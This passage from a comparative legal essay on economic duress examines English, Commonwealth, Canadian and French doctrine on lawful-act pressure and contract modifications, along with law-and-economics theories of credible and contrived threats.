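The judges again asked whether the pressure was unconscionable, and according to Stephenson Harwood's *States, take note*, they acknowledged that the standard was not particularly clear. They held that the trade restrictions were not illegitimate. Garske explains that states had used such measures for centuries and that no English court had ever treated them as duress. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment The Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc v Ukraine* (2023) explains that the threats of force, however, might be duress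 of the person, because an attack would almost inevitably involve violence against soldiers and civilians. They might also be duress of goods, because an attack would destroy property. The Supreme Court sent that part of the defence to trial.

Garske counts lawful threats to the person as a third category of lawful-act duress. The Supreme Court's best example was an earlier case in which Iraq threatened to use a company's employees as human shields unless the company signed a settlement. The threat was apparently lawful under Iraqi law, which governed the contract, but the English judges still called it duress. This category does not cover a party whose only fear is economic. Ukraine, for example, could not rely on severe trade pressure from a much larger neighbour.

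Companies and individuals have done no better in the lower courts. In *Heritage Travel and Tourism v Windhorst* (2021), one party offered to settle and threatened to tell potential investors about the other's breaches of contract. The judge thought the claim of duress had no reasonable prospect of success. In a 2022 case, the court found nothing illegitimate in a threat to enforce debts unless someone gave personal guarantees. In *Al Saif Group v Cable*, also in 2022, a man who had settled a valid claim about secret commissions under threat of prosecution could not set the settlement aside. The judge accepted, however, that a particularly terrifying threat might be duress even against someone who owed the money. In *Jewkes v Watson* (2023), the court struck out a claim of lawful-act duress, partly because it fell within neither of Lord Hodge's two categories.

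Garske sees these decisions as evidence that the test is workable. They show that judges can reject weak claims quickly, but because every claim failed, they don't show whether the test is as easy to apply to a stronger claim, or what a dependent company would have to prove to win.

A German borrower, RMH, also had difficulty proving duress in February 2026. In *GB Europe Management Services Limited v RMH Asset GmbH*, Judge Bird (2026) applied the three elements of duress to a loan of about €2.5 million. RMH was part of a group that had bought an insolvent pipe maker. It said the lender had wrongly accused the old company of default and had been slow to release its security over the assets. As a result, RMH said, it could borrow from nobody else and had to accept the loan or collapse.

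RMH served no witness statements in time, so it could not give its own evidence. The judge found that the default was real, that the old company had caused most of the delay, and that RMH had created the urgency. Other finance was probably available. RMH made its payments for eleven months and did not complain of pressure until March 2024, after the loan had fallen due. At the trial its director suggested that the lender should have asked whether RMH felt under pressure, but the judge rejected the idea that a lender had such a duty.

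### Australia, New Zealand and Singapore

Australian courts have not settled whether lawful-act duress exists. The New South Wales Court of Appeal limited duress to unlawful conduct in 2005, while appeal courts in Victoria and Western Australia have accepted lawful-act duress. The High Court of Australia left the question open in *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017). In that case, a wealthy man told his fiancée eleven days before their wedding, after her family had arrived from Eastern Europe, that he would not marry her unless she signed a pre-nuptial agreement. The court set the agreement aside because he had taken unconscientious advantage of her, so it did not have to decide whether his lawful threat was duress.

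The same court had dealt with a monopoly in 1924. The Australian Wheat Harvest Board had refused to sell more wheat to a miller unless he paid a surcharge on wheat it had already delivered to him. The High Court held that this was not illegitimate, because a seller can normally choose its customers and its terms. One judge distinguished between creating someone's business difficulties and refusing to relieve them. PIA's cut in the ticket allocation is hard to fit into that distinction, because the airline made the agent's difficulties worse by using a contractual right.

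New Zealand's courts accept lawful-act duress but apply it narrowly, as they did with the minority shareholder in *Dold v Murphy*. In 2018, Singapore's Court of Appeal refused to merge duress and undue influence into one broad doctrine of unconscionability, because it thought judges had no workable way to decide what was unconscionable. The case was not about duress, but the court's concern also applies to Lord Hodge's test.

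Lord Hodge expected courts in Canada and the United States to be more receptive to a claim like the agent's, because their contract law includes a general duty of good faith. The Delaware decision in Hopewell's favour supports his expectation so far, since Boomi, like PIA, had threatened only to end a relationship it was free to end.

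## New Brunswick and France: two laws that start from dependence

Times Travel had no reasonable alternative but still lost, because English law also requires illegitimate pressure. The highest court in the Canadian province of New Brunswick has dropped that requirement when a contract is modified, and the French Civil Code has a rule on the abuse of dependence that does not mention threats. Both laws still require more than dependence to cancel an agreement. New Brunswick's judges also ask whether the dependent party really consented, and French judges ask whether the other side abused its position and gained far too much.

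### The landing equipment at Fredericton

Nav Canada has a monopoly on air navigation services and equipment at Canada's public airports. In *NAV Canada v. Greater Fredericton Airport Authority Inc* (2008), the Court of Appeal of New Brunswick decided a dispute between Nav Canada and one of these airports. The airport had spent $6 million lengthening a runway. It asked Nav Canada to move the instrument landing system, which guides pilots down in poor visibility, from its other runway to the lengthened one, and agreed to pay for the move.

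Nav Canada decided it made more economic sense to replace the system's radio beacon with new distance-measuring equipment costing $223,000. It said the airport should pay for this too, and refused to install the system until the airport agreed. In January 2003 it wrote that it would not include the equipment in its next budget until the two sides settled who would pay. The airport had until 21 February, or the work would wait at least another year. On 20 February the airport told Nav Canada to go ahead, but wrote that an "arbitrary deadline" had forced it to provide the money "under protest". Nav Canada installed the equipment, and the airport refused to pay.

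An arbitrator found that the contract let Nav Canada choose new equipment but did not make the airport pay for it. He still decided for Nav Canada, because he thought the airport's letter had accepted a separate deal. A judge set his award aside, and in March 2008 the Court of Appeal also decided for the airport, because of economic duress. Justice Robertson wrote the judgment, and the other two judges agreed.

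Robertson dealt first with consideration. Nav Canada had promised nothing new, because once it chose to replace the beacon it already had to buy the replacement. Under *Stilk v Myrick*, that would have made the modification unenforceable. But Robertson thought the old rule invalidated the wrong agreements. He held that a modification can be binding without new consideration if it was not obtained by economic duress. This goes further than *Williams v Roffey*, where the judges still required a practical benefit. He also put the burden of proof on the party that wants to enforce the change.

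### Why Justice Robertson dropped illegitimate pressure

English judges took the requirement of illegitimate pressure largely from Lord Scarman, who had looked at the nature of both the pressure and the demand. Robertson thought this worked badly for modifications. The pressure is usually a threat to break the contract, and he thought a party has a right to do that as long as it pays damages. The demand is usually for more money, which is not illegitimate in itself. On this reasoning almost all pressure for a modification would be legitimate, and a judge who wanted to help the victim would have to find something else wrong with the other side's conduct.

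This argument is weaker than it looks, because English judges normally treat a breach of contract as unlawful, and a threat of one as the standard example of illegitimate pressure. Robertson is more convincing when he says that nobody has explained how to recognise illegitimate pressure that involves no crime, tort or bad faith. The UK Supreme Court later gave him some support, because all five judges rejected Times Travel's claim but disagreed about the test.

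He also feared that companies would plead good faith as a defence. He reasoned that a robber who takes a wallet at gunpoint has to return it, even if a third person was pointing a gun at the robber. His concern was the effect on the victim, who was entitled to performance on the original terms. Nav Canada may truly have believed that it did not have to pay for the equipment, but he held that this would be no defence.

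The result is hard on a supplier with a real problem. In the Restatement's example of the contractor who hits unforeseen rock while digging a cellar, the owner has to pay a reasonable new price. In New Brunswick, an owner with a half-dug cellar and no other contractor could probably agree under protest and then refuse to pay the extra. Robertson wrote that neither side may "cry 'hardship'" and demand new terms unless the contract provides for it or events have frustrated the contract, meaning they have legally ended it. He did give good faith a small role. A buyer who knows that its supplier is close to bankruptcy may have sound business reasons for paying more, and its consent is then real.

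### The test, step by step

Under Robertson's test, a court first asks whether the change resulted from pressure by the party that benefits. The contractor in *Williams v Roffey* could not have claimed duress, because it had suggested the extra money itself. A threat can be implied, though. Nav Canada had written only about its budget, but in practice this forced the airport to promise the money. Robertson expected well-advised companies to avoid threatening language, and he did not want careful wording to protect them.

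The dependent party must then have had no "practical alternative", which is much the same as a reasonable alternative in English law. A company that could have bought from someone else and sued for the difference fails at this stage. The airport easily met this requirement because it could not use another provider, and without the landing system it would have lost the use of its longer runway for at least a year. Robertson used Nav Canada's monopoly as evidence that the airport had no choice, but he did not try to control the monopoly itself.

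A lack of alternatives is still only evidence of duress. The last step is to decide whether the dependent party consented anyway, and Robertson listed three things to examine:

- whether it received new consideration for its promise;
- whether it made the promise "under protest" or "without prejudice", a phrase that reserves its existing rights;
- if it did not, whether it took reasonable steps to reject the change as soon as practicable.

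He expected consideration to matter less than the other two. The airport had received none, had protested in writing, and had never paid. Someone who does not protest may still succeed, but has to act once the threat is no longer effective.

A party under pressure can still consent. Robertson discussed *Pao On v Lau Yiu Long*, a 1979 appeal to the Privy Council in London, in which the seller of a company refused to complete the sale unless the buyers gave him a better guarantee against a fall in the price of some shares. The buyers took legal advice, wanted to avoid a lawsuit and bad publicity, and thought the guarantee carried little real risk. When the share price fell, they claimed duress. They lost because they had considered the matter carefully and misjudged the risk.

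Robertson found older support for his approach in *Knutson v Bourkes Syndicate*, a 1941 Supreme Court of Canada decision. One party refused to complete a land sale unless the other paid an extra 15 per cent. The party that paid got its money back because it had paid under protest, even though the party that demanded the extra thought it had a contractual right to it.

He limited his test to changes in existing commercial contracts, and thought employment contracts might need special treatment. Illegitimate pressure may still matter when two companies first make a contract, or when someone wants damages for duress as well as cancellation of the contract. The parties' size and experience do not matter much. Neither does legal advice, since a lawyer may simply confirm that the client has no choice.

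### Ontario's two-part test

Ontario courts still require the pressure to be illegitimate. In *Stott v. Merit Inv* (1988), the Ontario Court of Appeal considered the case of a securities salesman whose client's account had left his firm with a $66,000 loss. He signed an agreement accepting liability because, he said, he was afraid for his job. According to Robertson, the court found duress but held the salesman to the agreement because he had waited several years to challenge it. Riverview Legal Group's *Duress & Undue Pressure* (2021) reproduces a passage stating that the pressure must be of a kind "which the law does not regard as legitimate".

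*Techform v Wolda* (2001), also from the Ontario Court of Appeal, is closer to *Times Travel*. Mr Wolda did research for Techform under a yearly contract that either side could end on 60 days' notice. In 1993 the company required him to sign over all his inventions to keep the work. Four years later he invented something patentable and asked for payment. The trial judge released him from the 1993 agreement, but the appeal court enforced it. It found that Techform had given consideration by implicitly promising not to dismiss him for a reasonable time, and that there had been no duress.

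In 2020 the same court restated the test in *Kawartha Capital*. A party must show that pressure left it no choice but to submit, and that the pressure was illegitimate. To decide whether the party had a choice, judges consider whether it protested, had an effective alternative, received independent legal advice, and tried to escape the agreement afterwards. Most of this overlaps with Robertson's test. The main differences are that Ontario considers legal advice, and that a party with no alternative can still lose if the pressure was legitimate.

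By 2026 the Ontario test was the more widely used of the two, and judges were applying it even in New Brunswick. In March that year, the province's trial court, the Court of King's Bench of New Brunswick (2026), considered a dispute between a diesel repair business and the owner of its premises. The business said it had agreed to buy the property for $400,000 in instalments. The owner said the business was only renting and told it to leave. Their lawyers negotiated a settlement under which the business would buy the property for $475,000, but the business later backed out and claimed economic duress.

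Justice Morrison applied the test from *Kawartha Capital*, and the business failed on all four factors. It did not protest, and it had lawyers throughout. It could have sued on the earlier deal and asked for an injunction against eviction. It paid a $40,000 deposit and turned against the settlement only after it needed more time to complete the purchase. He did not need to decide whether the pressure was illegitimate.

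The business would probably have lost under Robertson's test too, because it had practical alternatives. The case is therefore better evidence of which test lawyers now use than of any change in the result. A trial judge cannot overrule the province's Court of Appeal. The case may also have fallen outside *NAV Canada*, because it concerned a settlement between people who disagreed about whether they had a contract of sale. But a party elsewhere in Canada that relies on Robertson's reasoning has to persuade a court to depart from the Ontario cases. When Robertson wrote in 2008, the Supreme Court of Canada had not ruled on the modern doctrine.

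### A children's dictionary and article 1143

French lawyers call duress *violence*, though it need not involve physical force. The 2002 decision behind France's rule on the abuse of dependence concerned a former editor at the publisher Larousse-Bordas. She had worked there since 1972, and had helped create a children's dictionary called *Mini débutants* in addition to her normal duties. In June 1984 she sold the company the rights to it for a lump sum. The company dismissed her in 1996, and the next year she sued to cancel the agreement.

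According to mafr.fr's *Jurisprudence. Civ., 1ière, 3 avril 2002*, the Paris Court of Appeal decided for her because an employee is economically dependent on her employer. The Cour de cassation (2002), the highest civil court, quashed the decision. It held that the company had to have abusively exploited her dependence to profit from her fear of a harm that directly threatened her legitimate interests. The Paris judges had not found that a redundancy plan threatened her own job in 1984, or that the company had used such a threat to persuade her.

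The editor therefore lost the case that established the principle. The legal scholar Denis Mazeaud remarked that the court would accept economic dependence as a ground of duress only with great caution. That caution makes sense because almost every employee depends on an employer, and if dependence alone amounted to duress, many employment agreements would be in doubt.

The principle entered the Civil Code in October 2016 as article 1143. The wording in French Business Law's *Article 1143 of the French Civil Code* has four elements: one party is in a state of dependence on the other, the other party abuses that dependence, the dependent party makes a commitment it would not have made without that constraint, and the other party gains a "manifestly excessive advantage" from it. A court that finds all four can annul the contract.

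The original version covered a party in a state of dependence without saying on whom. In 2018 Parliament narrowed it to dependence on the other party to the contract. A company that is desperate because its bank has failed would not seem to qualify for protection against a supplier it has just met, but a company that can buy only from that supplier might.

The requirement of an excessive advantage has no equivalent among the three English elements. The closest rule in this field is in section 176 of the American Restatement, under which the second group of threats is improper only if the resulting exchange is unfair.

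### How French judges have read the article

In January 2025 the Cour de cassation explained how to measure the advantage (Cour de cassation, 2025, no. 23-21.150). The case was about a family settlement over a will. One man complained that relatives had threatened him with a lawsuit and obtained about €2.15 million, nearly three times what they could have won in court. The judges ruled that a court must also consider what the paying party received under the contract, so a large payment is not excessive because of its size alone.

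Rémy Libchaber found this unconvincing in the RDC (2025), a French journal of contract law, because he could not see how the criterion would work in general. Later that year, in the same journal, Mathias Latina understood it as an instruction to compare what each side had obtained. He also noted that the decision touched on whether a claimant has to prove abuse separately from the excessive advantage. If the advantage is enough to prove the abuse, article 1143 comes close to a rule against very unequal exchanges with anyone who is dependent.

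The most recent major ruling, of 4 June 2026, annulled a lease that elderly parents in Corsica had granted to one of their sons. It covered 72 hectares of vines and orchards, with farm buildings and winemaking equipment. Lefebvre Dalloz, a legal publisher, gives the rent as €833.33 a month, which is about €139 a hectare per year even if none of the rent was for the buildings and equipment. After the parents died, the other son went to court. The judges found that both parents had been in severe mental and physical decline, and that the son who held the lease knew it.

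The Cour de cassation upheld the annulment. According to Pinsent Masons' *French Supreme Court broadens protection against abuse of vulnerability in contract formation*, the judges held that a claimant need not prove any "positive acts of threat or pressure", and that dependence can result from a vulnerability that the other party knows about. This reading is generous because the text now requires dependence on the other party, and old age and confusion would have made the parents vulnerable to anyone. English lawyers would probably treat the case as an unconscionable bargain or undue influence. Pinsent Masons thinks it is still unclear whether courts will extend the reasoning to disputes between businesses, although the article was originally meant to address economic dependence.

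### What each rule would have done for Times Travel

Times Travel, the travel agent, would probably have lost under Robertson's test, because the test covers only changes to an existing contract. PIA was ending the old contract, as it was entitled to do, and offering a new one. Times Travel could answer that the waiver took away commission it had already earned under the old contract, which still had five weeks to run when Times Travel signed. But Robertson wanted to protect a party's right to performance on the original terms, and those terms gave Times Travel no right to 300 tickets or to another contract.

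If a court did apply the test, Times Travel would have a reasonable case. PIA had exerted pressure, and both sides accepted that there was no alternative. PIA's honest belief that it owed no basic commission, which defeated the claim under Lord Burrows's test, would be no defence. Times Travel would have more difficulty showing that it had not consented. The UK Supreme Court recorded that the new agreement offered it a productivity scheme in return for the waiver, and it also got its tickets back. The judgment mentions reluctance but no written protest. Times Travel sued on 31 December 2014, more than two years after it signed. It could explain the delay, as Loral did, if it still needed PIA's tickets throughout.

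Article 1143 suits the facts better, since it applies to new contracts and does not require an unlawful threat. Times Travel depended on PIA for almost everything it sold, and would not have signed the waiver otherwise. PIA also threatened the agent's business directly, by cutting its tickets to a fifth of their previous number, and used the resulting fear to get what it wanted. The Paris judges found no such conduct in the dictionary case. The trial judge found that PIA had designed its notice and new terms to make agents lose their existing claims, which would be good evidence of abuse. PIA's honest belief might count against a finding of abuse, as the article does not define the term.

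The excessive advantage would be harder to prove. PIA escaped a debt of more than £800,000, but under the 2025 ruling a French court would also have to value what Times Travel received, including a further period as PIA's agent. PIA would say that this was worth a great deal to a business that could not survive without it. That argument is unattractive because the more the agent depended on the airline, the more the airline could take before its advantage looked excessive. A judge could avoid this by asking what such an agency would normally cost. By that measure, giving up £800,000 looks very one-sided, and Times Travel should win as long as the courts are willing to apply the article between businesses.

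### The danger to ordinary bargains

In many ordinary agreements, one party badly needs the other. A shop needs its landlord, and a small manufacturer may sell everything to a single customer. If need could undo a contract, nobody could safely deal with such a business, and its landlord or customer might ask for worse terms to cover the risk. Lord Burrows was thinking of this when he rejected a test from the textbook *Chitty on Contracts*, under which a court would ask whether a demand "goes substantially beyond what is normal or legitimate in commercial arrangements". He thought the test too uncertain, and "manifestly excessive advantage" is open to the same complaint.

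The French phrase protects the great majority of contracts, since a court cannot annul a contract whose terms are fair or even moderately harsh. It also lets a stronger party protect itself by offering something of real value in return. But it requires judges to assess the value of a bargain, which English courts try hard to avoid. Article 1143 might forbid the very large fee that a monopolist may charge for a new contract in England. Pinsent Masons warns that a broad reading of the article could let parties attack contracts simply because they are economically unbalanced.

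By relying on protest, Robertson avoids having to set a fair price. The other side learns at once from a written protest that the new terms may not last, and it can then decide whether to perform, negotiate or ask a court about its rights. A company that agrees willingly and regrets it later will usually have no written protest to show. However, protesting is easy, so a well-advised company could attach a protest to every concession it makes. Robertson answers that a protest achieves nothing if the company had a practical alternative.

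The parties who most need the words are also the least able to use them, because the party pressing them may refuse to accept the words, as the Forest Service did. Robertson allowed for this by letting a party that stayed silent object once the pressure has gone. That is fair to the dependent party, but while the dependence lasts, an honest supplier cannot be sure of keeping a price increase. A supplier that cannot survive at the old price may therefore do better to close than to rely on an increase that its customer can reclaim.

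## Proposals to judge a threat by what would happen without the demand

Duress law exists to protect the dependent party. But if a supplier would really stop work unless it got more money, a court that cancels the extra payment may leave the next buyer in that position with no performance at all. Aivazian, Trebilcock and Penny (1984), in *The Law of Contract Modifications*, describe this as a paradox. A contract modification may be the product of extortion, which is a reason to presume it invalid, but it also reflects what both sides thought was best for them, which is a reason to presume it valid. Several law and economics scholars have tried to resolve the paradox by looking at what the party demanding more would have done if the price had stayed the same.

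### A supplier that would really stop

Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay 100 for goods that are worth 200 to it. The supplier expected to spend 80 on them, but its cost rises to 130 before delivery. If the supplier breaks the contract, the buyer loses a gain of 100 and could recover only 20 of it in damages, because the supplier has little money and a lawsuit would be slow.

At the old price, the supplier loses 30 if it delivers and 20 if it refuses. Its threat to refuse is therefore credible, meaning it would gain by carrying out the threat if the buyer turned down its demand. The two then agree on a new price of 115, so the supplier loses only 15 and the buyer gains 85 instead of the 20 it would gain from a breach. Any price between 110 and 180 would leave both better off than a breach.

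But suppose the supplier knows that a court will cancel the increase. It expects to end up with 100 whatever the buyer promises, so it refuses to deliver and pays the 20. The buyer is 65 worse off than if its promise to pay 115 had been binding.

If the supplier's cost had stayed at 80, the supplier would make 20 by delivering at the old price and lose 20 by refusing. Its threat would be a bluff, so a court could cancel the price increase without putting delivery at risk.

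| | Delivery at 100 | Delivery at 115 | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | +100 | +85 | +20 |
| Supplier, if its cost is 130 | −30 | −15 | −20 |
| Supplier, if its cost is 80 | +20 | +35 | −20 |

A buyer that could see the supplier's costs would recognise the bluff and refuse to pay, but it often can't see them. Paying 115 gains the buyer 85 for certain, while refusing gains it 100 if the supplier is bluffing and 20 if not. On these figures, the buyer does better to pay whenever it thinks the threat is more than about 19 per cent likely to be real, so a bluff can succeed even against a sensible buyer.

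### Enforcing what a credible threat obtained

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2003), in *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats*, propose that courts enforce a modification whenever the threat behind it was credible, even if it was "blatantly coercive". A judge would compare the supplier's loss from performing at the old price with its loss from a breach. If the supplier was bluffing and the buyer believed the threat, the judge could cancel the increase. A supplier whose cost was still 80 would then have no reason to demand more.

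Under this proposal, courts would stop asking whether the dependent party had a reasonable alternative. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar think the question is redundant, because a buyer with another supplier or an adequate lawsuit would have refused the demand. Every buyer that gave in would be found to have lacked a reasonable alternative, so a court that relied on this test would in effect cancel every modification.

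This is a fair criticism of a court that looks only at the dependent party's position. New Brunswick's court comes close to that, although it also considers whether the party consented. The criticism is less fair to the Restatement, under which a contractor who hits unforeseen rock can keep a reasonable new price even if the owner had no other choice.

Their main example is Galtaco, the failing foundry company that demanded higher prices from the brake maker Kelsey-Hayes. They conclude that Galtaco stayed open only because of the increase, and that it would have closed earlier and left Kelsey-Hayes without castings if it had expected to lose the extra money. They describe the decision as a refusal to enforce the increase, though the judge only sent the claim of duress to trial. They also object to the requirement that the buyer protest, because a protest may lead the supplier to break the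 contract.

Judge Cooley reasoned this way in the Michigan ice case. Judge Posner did too in 1983, when he explained that if a party cannot bind itself to new terms, the other side will not offer them.

The proposal would not protect every supplier whose costs had risen. The refuse contractor in Newport kept his extra $10,000 a year, but Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar suspect he would have finished the contract at a loss to stay on good terms with the city. If so, his threat was not credible. They are also sceptical of a seller that says it will leave because someone else has offered more, since the higher price would help it pay damages.

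A supplier that would really stop work at a price of 100 may still be bluffing when it says it will accept nothing less than 170. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar would let courts cap the new price at about the lowest price that would keep the supplier working, which is 110 in the example. A buyer could also protect itself by promising this minimum before the supplier demands more, since the supplier would then do better to perform than to breach. But the buyer would have to know the minimum roughly, or trust a court to work it out later.

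### Contrived threats and uncontrived warnings

Elhauge objects that the credible-threat test takes the threat as given, since a judge applying it asks only whether the supplier would carry out its threat after making it. Elhauge would instead ask what the supplier would have done if it had been unable to make any threat. If it would have stopped work anyway, its warning is uncontrived, and the court should enforce the new price. If it would have performed, its threat is contrived, and the court should cancel the new price even if the supplier would now carry out the threat.

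His proof compares how the two sides rank three outcomes: the original contract, the modified contract and the threatened act. The dependent party prefers the original contract to the modified one, or the pressing party would not have needed a threat. It also prefers the modified contract to the threatened act, or it would have refused. The pressing party likes the modified contract best, which leaves open only whether it ranks the original contract or the threatened act second.

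If the law prevents the supplier in the example from getting a new price, it will take its second choice, which depends on its cost. When its cost is 130, it will breach, and both sides will be worse off than under the modified contract. When its cost is 80, it will deliver at 100 as it promised.

Elhauge argues that when the parties sign their contract, a rule against contrived threats benefits even the party that might have made them. A buyer that expects such threats will offer a lower price and invest less in the deal. If a change to the contract would produce more value than it costs the buyer, the supplier can offer the buyer a share of that value instead of making a threat. If the buyer wrongly thinks a threat is a bluff, the supplier may carry it out, which leaves both worse off.

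He finds that this distinction fits the decided cases well. On the facts the courts accepted, the fishermen in *Alaska Packers* had no good reason to walk out, since they would have lost the season's wages and had to pay their own way home, so their threat was contrived. If another firm in Alaska had offered them $90, and they could not have paid damages for leaving, a demand for $100 would have been a warning. He thinks something similar explains the earlier rise from $50 to $60, because the company would hardly have agreed to it in San Francisco if it could still have hired other men for less.

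In *Austin v Loral*, the gear maker, Austin, said its costs had gone up. Elhauge does not believe this was why it made the threat, because a company that loses money on gears does not usually insist on making more of them. Higher costs on future gears also could not explain why Austin wanted more money for gears it had already delivered. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar find the facts ambiguous under their own test. Austin stopped deliveries, which suggests its threat was serious, but it was solvent and could perhaps have afforded full damages.

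The distinction also works when nobody threatens a breach. In *Wolf v Marlton*, a 1959 New Jersey case, a couple had agreed to buy a new house but decided to divorce and wanted their deposit back. They threatened to complete the purchase and resell to someone "undesirable", to reduce the value of the builder's other land nearby. They were free to resell to anyone, but the court held that such a threat was wrongful if its sole purpose was to injure the builder's business. Elhauge agrees, because without the threat the couple would have had no reason to look for an unwelcome buyer. If such a buyer had already offered them 10 per cent above the market price, they could properly have told the builder about the offer.

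### Threats made credible in advance

The two tests give different results when a party would carry out a threat only because it had made one. The supplier whose cost is still 80 would be 40 worse off if it refused for good than if it performed. But suppliers usually withhold goods one day at a time. Each day may cost the supplier very little and the buyer a great deal, so the supplier can expect the buyer to give in soon. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar accept that such a threat is credible, so their test would protect the new price. Elhauge would cancel the new price, because the supplier would not have stopped for even a day without the prospect of more money.

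A supplier's reputation can have the same effect. If the supplier backs down once, other customers may ignore its threats, so it may prefer to carry out a threat at a loss. But a reputation for carrying out threats is valuable only if courts will enforce the agreements that later threats obtain. The threat's credibility then depends on the rule the court adopts, so the court cannot use credibility to choose the rule. Elhauge says that Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar acknowledge this circularity. It is probably his best argument for asking what would happen in a world without threats.

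A supplier can also make its threat credible before it demands anything. Suppose its cost has risen to 112. It would lose 12 by performing and 20 by refusing, so it has no credible threat. It then borrows heavily from lenders who would be paid before the buyer, which reduces the damages it can pay to 10. It would now lose less by refusing than by performing, and a buyer that can recover only 10 might agree to pay almost 190. The supplier could also let its costs rise to 125, so that it would lose 25 by performing, which is more than it would lose by refusing.

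Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar concede that such manoeuvres are wasteful and weaken the case for their test. They reply that courts could refuse to enforce a modification if someone can prove the manipulation. The parties could also agree at the outset that the buyer will pay the supplier's actual costs plus a margin. This would remove the supplier's reason to inflate costs for a threat, but the buyer would have to bear any genuine rise. Neglect, such as failing to line up a second source of materials and so making a shortage more likely, is harder to prove than deliberate borrowing. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar answer that such neglect usually costs the supplier something too.

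Elhauge's test needs no exception. The supplier would not have taken on the debt if it could not have used the debt to make a threat, so the threat is contrived. Seidenfeld and Mungan (2015), in *Investments to Make Threats Credible, Rent-Seeking, and Duress*, reach a similar result. They would let the dependent party cancel a commitment that the other side obtained by investing solely to transfer wealth rather than create it.

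A party may also deliberately increase the other side's need. Shavell (2007), in *Contractual Holdup and Legal Intervention*, imagines a builder who uses a needlessly expensive method that no other builder knows, then threatens to stop halfway through the job unless the owner pays more. Shavell would cancel the new price however reasonable it looked, because builders would not create the need if they could not profit from it. This gives an economic reason for the results in *Borrelli v Ting* and *The Cenk K*, where the judges relied on misconduct by the party applying the pressure.

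When the need arose by accident, Shavell would cancel the agreement only if the price was excessive. In one of his examples, a restaurant loses its electricity on the afternoon of New Year's Eve, and the only electrician in town charges $2,000 for an hour's work that normally costs $80. If courts cancelled all such agreements, the electrician might stay at home. A limit on the price would still let the restaurant open, but judges would have to set it carefully. If they allowed a tugboat's owner less than the real cost of a rescue in high seas, the tugboat would not go out, and the ship in distress might sink.

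### What a court can find out

All these proposals depend on facts that the party making the threat knows best. Years later, a judge may have to work out what delivery would have cost the supplier, how much the supplier could have paid in damages, and what it would have done if the buyer had refused.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar have a partial answer. Suppose courts fail to recognise a genuine rise in costs one time in five, but never accept a false one. A supplier that needs an increase of 15 can then ask for 18.75, which is worth 15 on average given the risk of losing in court. The buyer can accept this because it has a one-in-five chance of getting the increase back. If courts also believe some false claims, bluffing becomes worthwhile again and buyers may refuse some genuine demands. In their model, buyers still do better than they would if courts cancelled every increase.

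They also suggest simple presumptions that would make the judge's task easier. A court could presume that a threat was credible if the supplier was close to insolvency, or if a market change had made the contract unprofitable. But courts would then treat some bluffs as credible threats. A supplier may be losing money on a contract and still prefer to perform, because damages or the loss of a customer would cost it more.

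Elhauge would normally require an objective reason for the threatened act, because anger is easy to fake and people can work themselves into it to make their threats more convincing. He accepts that this rule will sometimes defeat a genuine warning, since some people really would walk out in anger even if it harmed them. Refusing to enforce a new deal with such people can hurt the other side.

### Bayern's criticism of the rent-seeking test

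In *Duress as Rent-Seeking*, Seidenfeld and Mungan propose that a threat is wrongful when its motive is rent-seeking, or trying to take wealth from others without producing any. Their test is close to Elhauge's, since a threat that would bring no benefit except a payment from the other side is usually contrived.

Bayern (2015), in *The Limitations of Economic Reasoning in Analyzing Duress*, tests the idea on a man who plans to plant trees in his front garden and a neighbour who pays him not to. Under the rent-seeking test, the agreement is binding if the man likes trees, but not if he only wanted the money. Bayern thinks no court could tell the difference, because the man can always say he likes trees. He might even learn to like them so that he could charge the neighbour. The test would then encourage people to become willing to carry out their threats anyway.

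This example is much harder to judge than most commercial disputes, because no records show how much a person enjoys trees. A foundry, by contrast, has accounts, and a court can see whether it closes or stays open. But a company can shape its long-term plans so that a later threat looks like ordinary business, and Bayern doubts that courts can trace motives over many years.

He also objects to the test when the parties already have a contract. A supplier that agrees to a fixed price usually takes the risk that its costs will rise. If it can demand more whenever breaching would suit it better than performing, the buyer has lost much of what it bargained for. The same objection applies equally to the credible-threat test and to Elhauge's warnings. Bayern would have courts consider how far circumstances had changed, which changes the contract had already dealt with, how much the threat restricted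 the other side's options, and whether the party seeking to modify the contract acted in good faith.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar reply that the buyer cannot leave the risk with the supplier because damages are weak. In the example, the contract promised the buyer a gain of 100. The buyer keeps 85 if the court enforces the new price and gets 20 if the supplier breaches, so cancelling the increase does not give it the original bargain. The same reasoning applies to the worry that buyers will invest less in a contract if the supplier can reopen it, because a breach may destroy more of the investment than a higher price would.

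This reply is strong when the supplier is nearly insolvent. It is weaker when a court can order the supplier to keep delivering, as the Michigan court did with the sunroof maker Webasto, because the buyer then has a real prospect of delivery at the old price. Bayern says that Seidenfeld and Mungan themselves assume courts would make such orders in modification cases. He objects that courts do not always do so, and that an order helps little if the supplier cannot afford to comply.

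Seidenfeld and Mungan also make an exception for ordinary negotiation. A bookseller who turns down $5 for a book he values at less is technically rent-seeking, because he is only trying to get a larger share of the gain. They would allow this because bargaining is the least wasteful way to find out whether a sale would create value. Bayern calls the exception arbitrary, since an economist should regard losing a chance to gain $500 as no better than destroying $500.

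### Unfair prices and weak suppliers

These tests may also protect a party that behaves badly. Bayern points out that the rent-seeking test would uphold the bargain of a rescuer who charges a stranded traveller $100,000, because a rescue is costly and the rescuer would gain by driving on. Kiener and Patterson give the example of a manufacturer that urgently needs a machine part for a government contract. Its regular supplier has the part in stock but demands five times the usual price. They call this coercion because the supplier is exploiting the emergency, and they think the supplier's conduct, rather than what it would otherwise have done, should decide whether it can enforce the deal.

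The philosopher Robert Nozick similarly judged threats partly by what morality requires, so announcing a wrong that one was going to commit anyway could still be an improper threat. Elhauge answers that if the law prevents people from bargaining over such a warning, the wrong will happen. A legislature that wants to stop the wrong should increase the penalty for it.

Elhauge allows for a fair price, which he defines as the least that would persuade the pressing party to perform. In an example he takes from the Restatement, a supplier has agreed to sell metal castings for 50 cents, the cost of metal has risen, and other suppliers charge 55 cents but would take several months to deliver. The supplier may really be unable to continue at 50 cents, but that would not excuse a demand for 75 cents. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2004), in *Credible Coercion*, accept that cancelling a concession can help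 the victim if the threat was not credible, or if the law can deter people from making such threats. The second possibility is close to Elhauge's reason for cancelling concessions obtained by a contrived threat.

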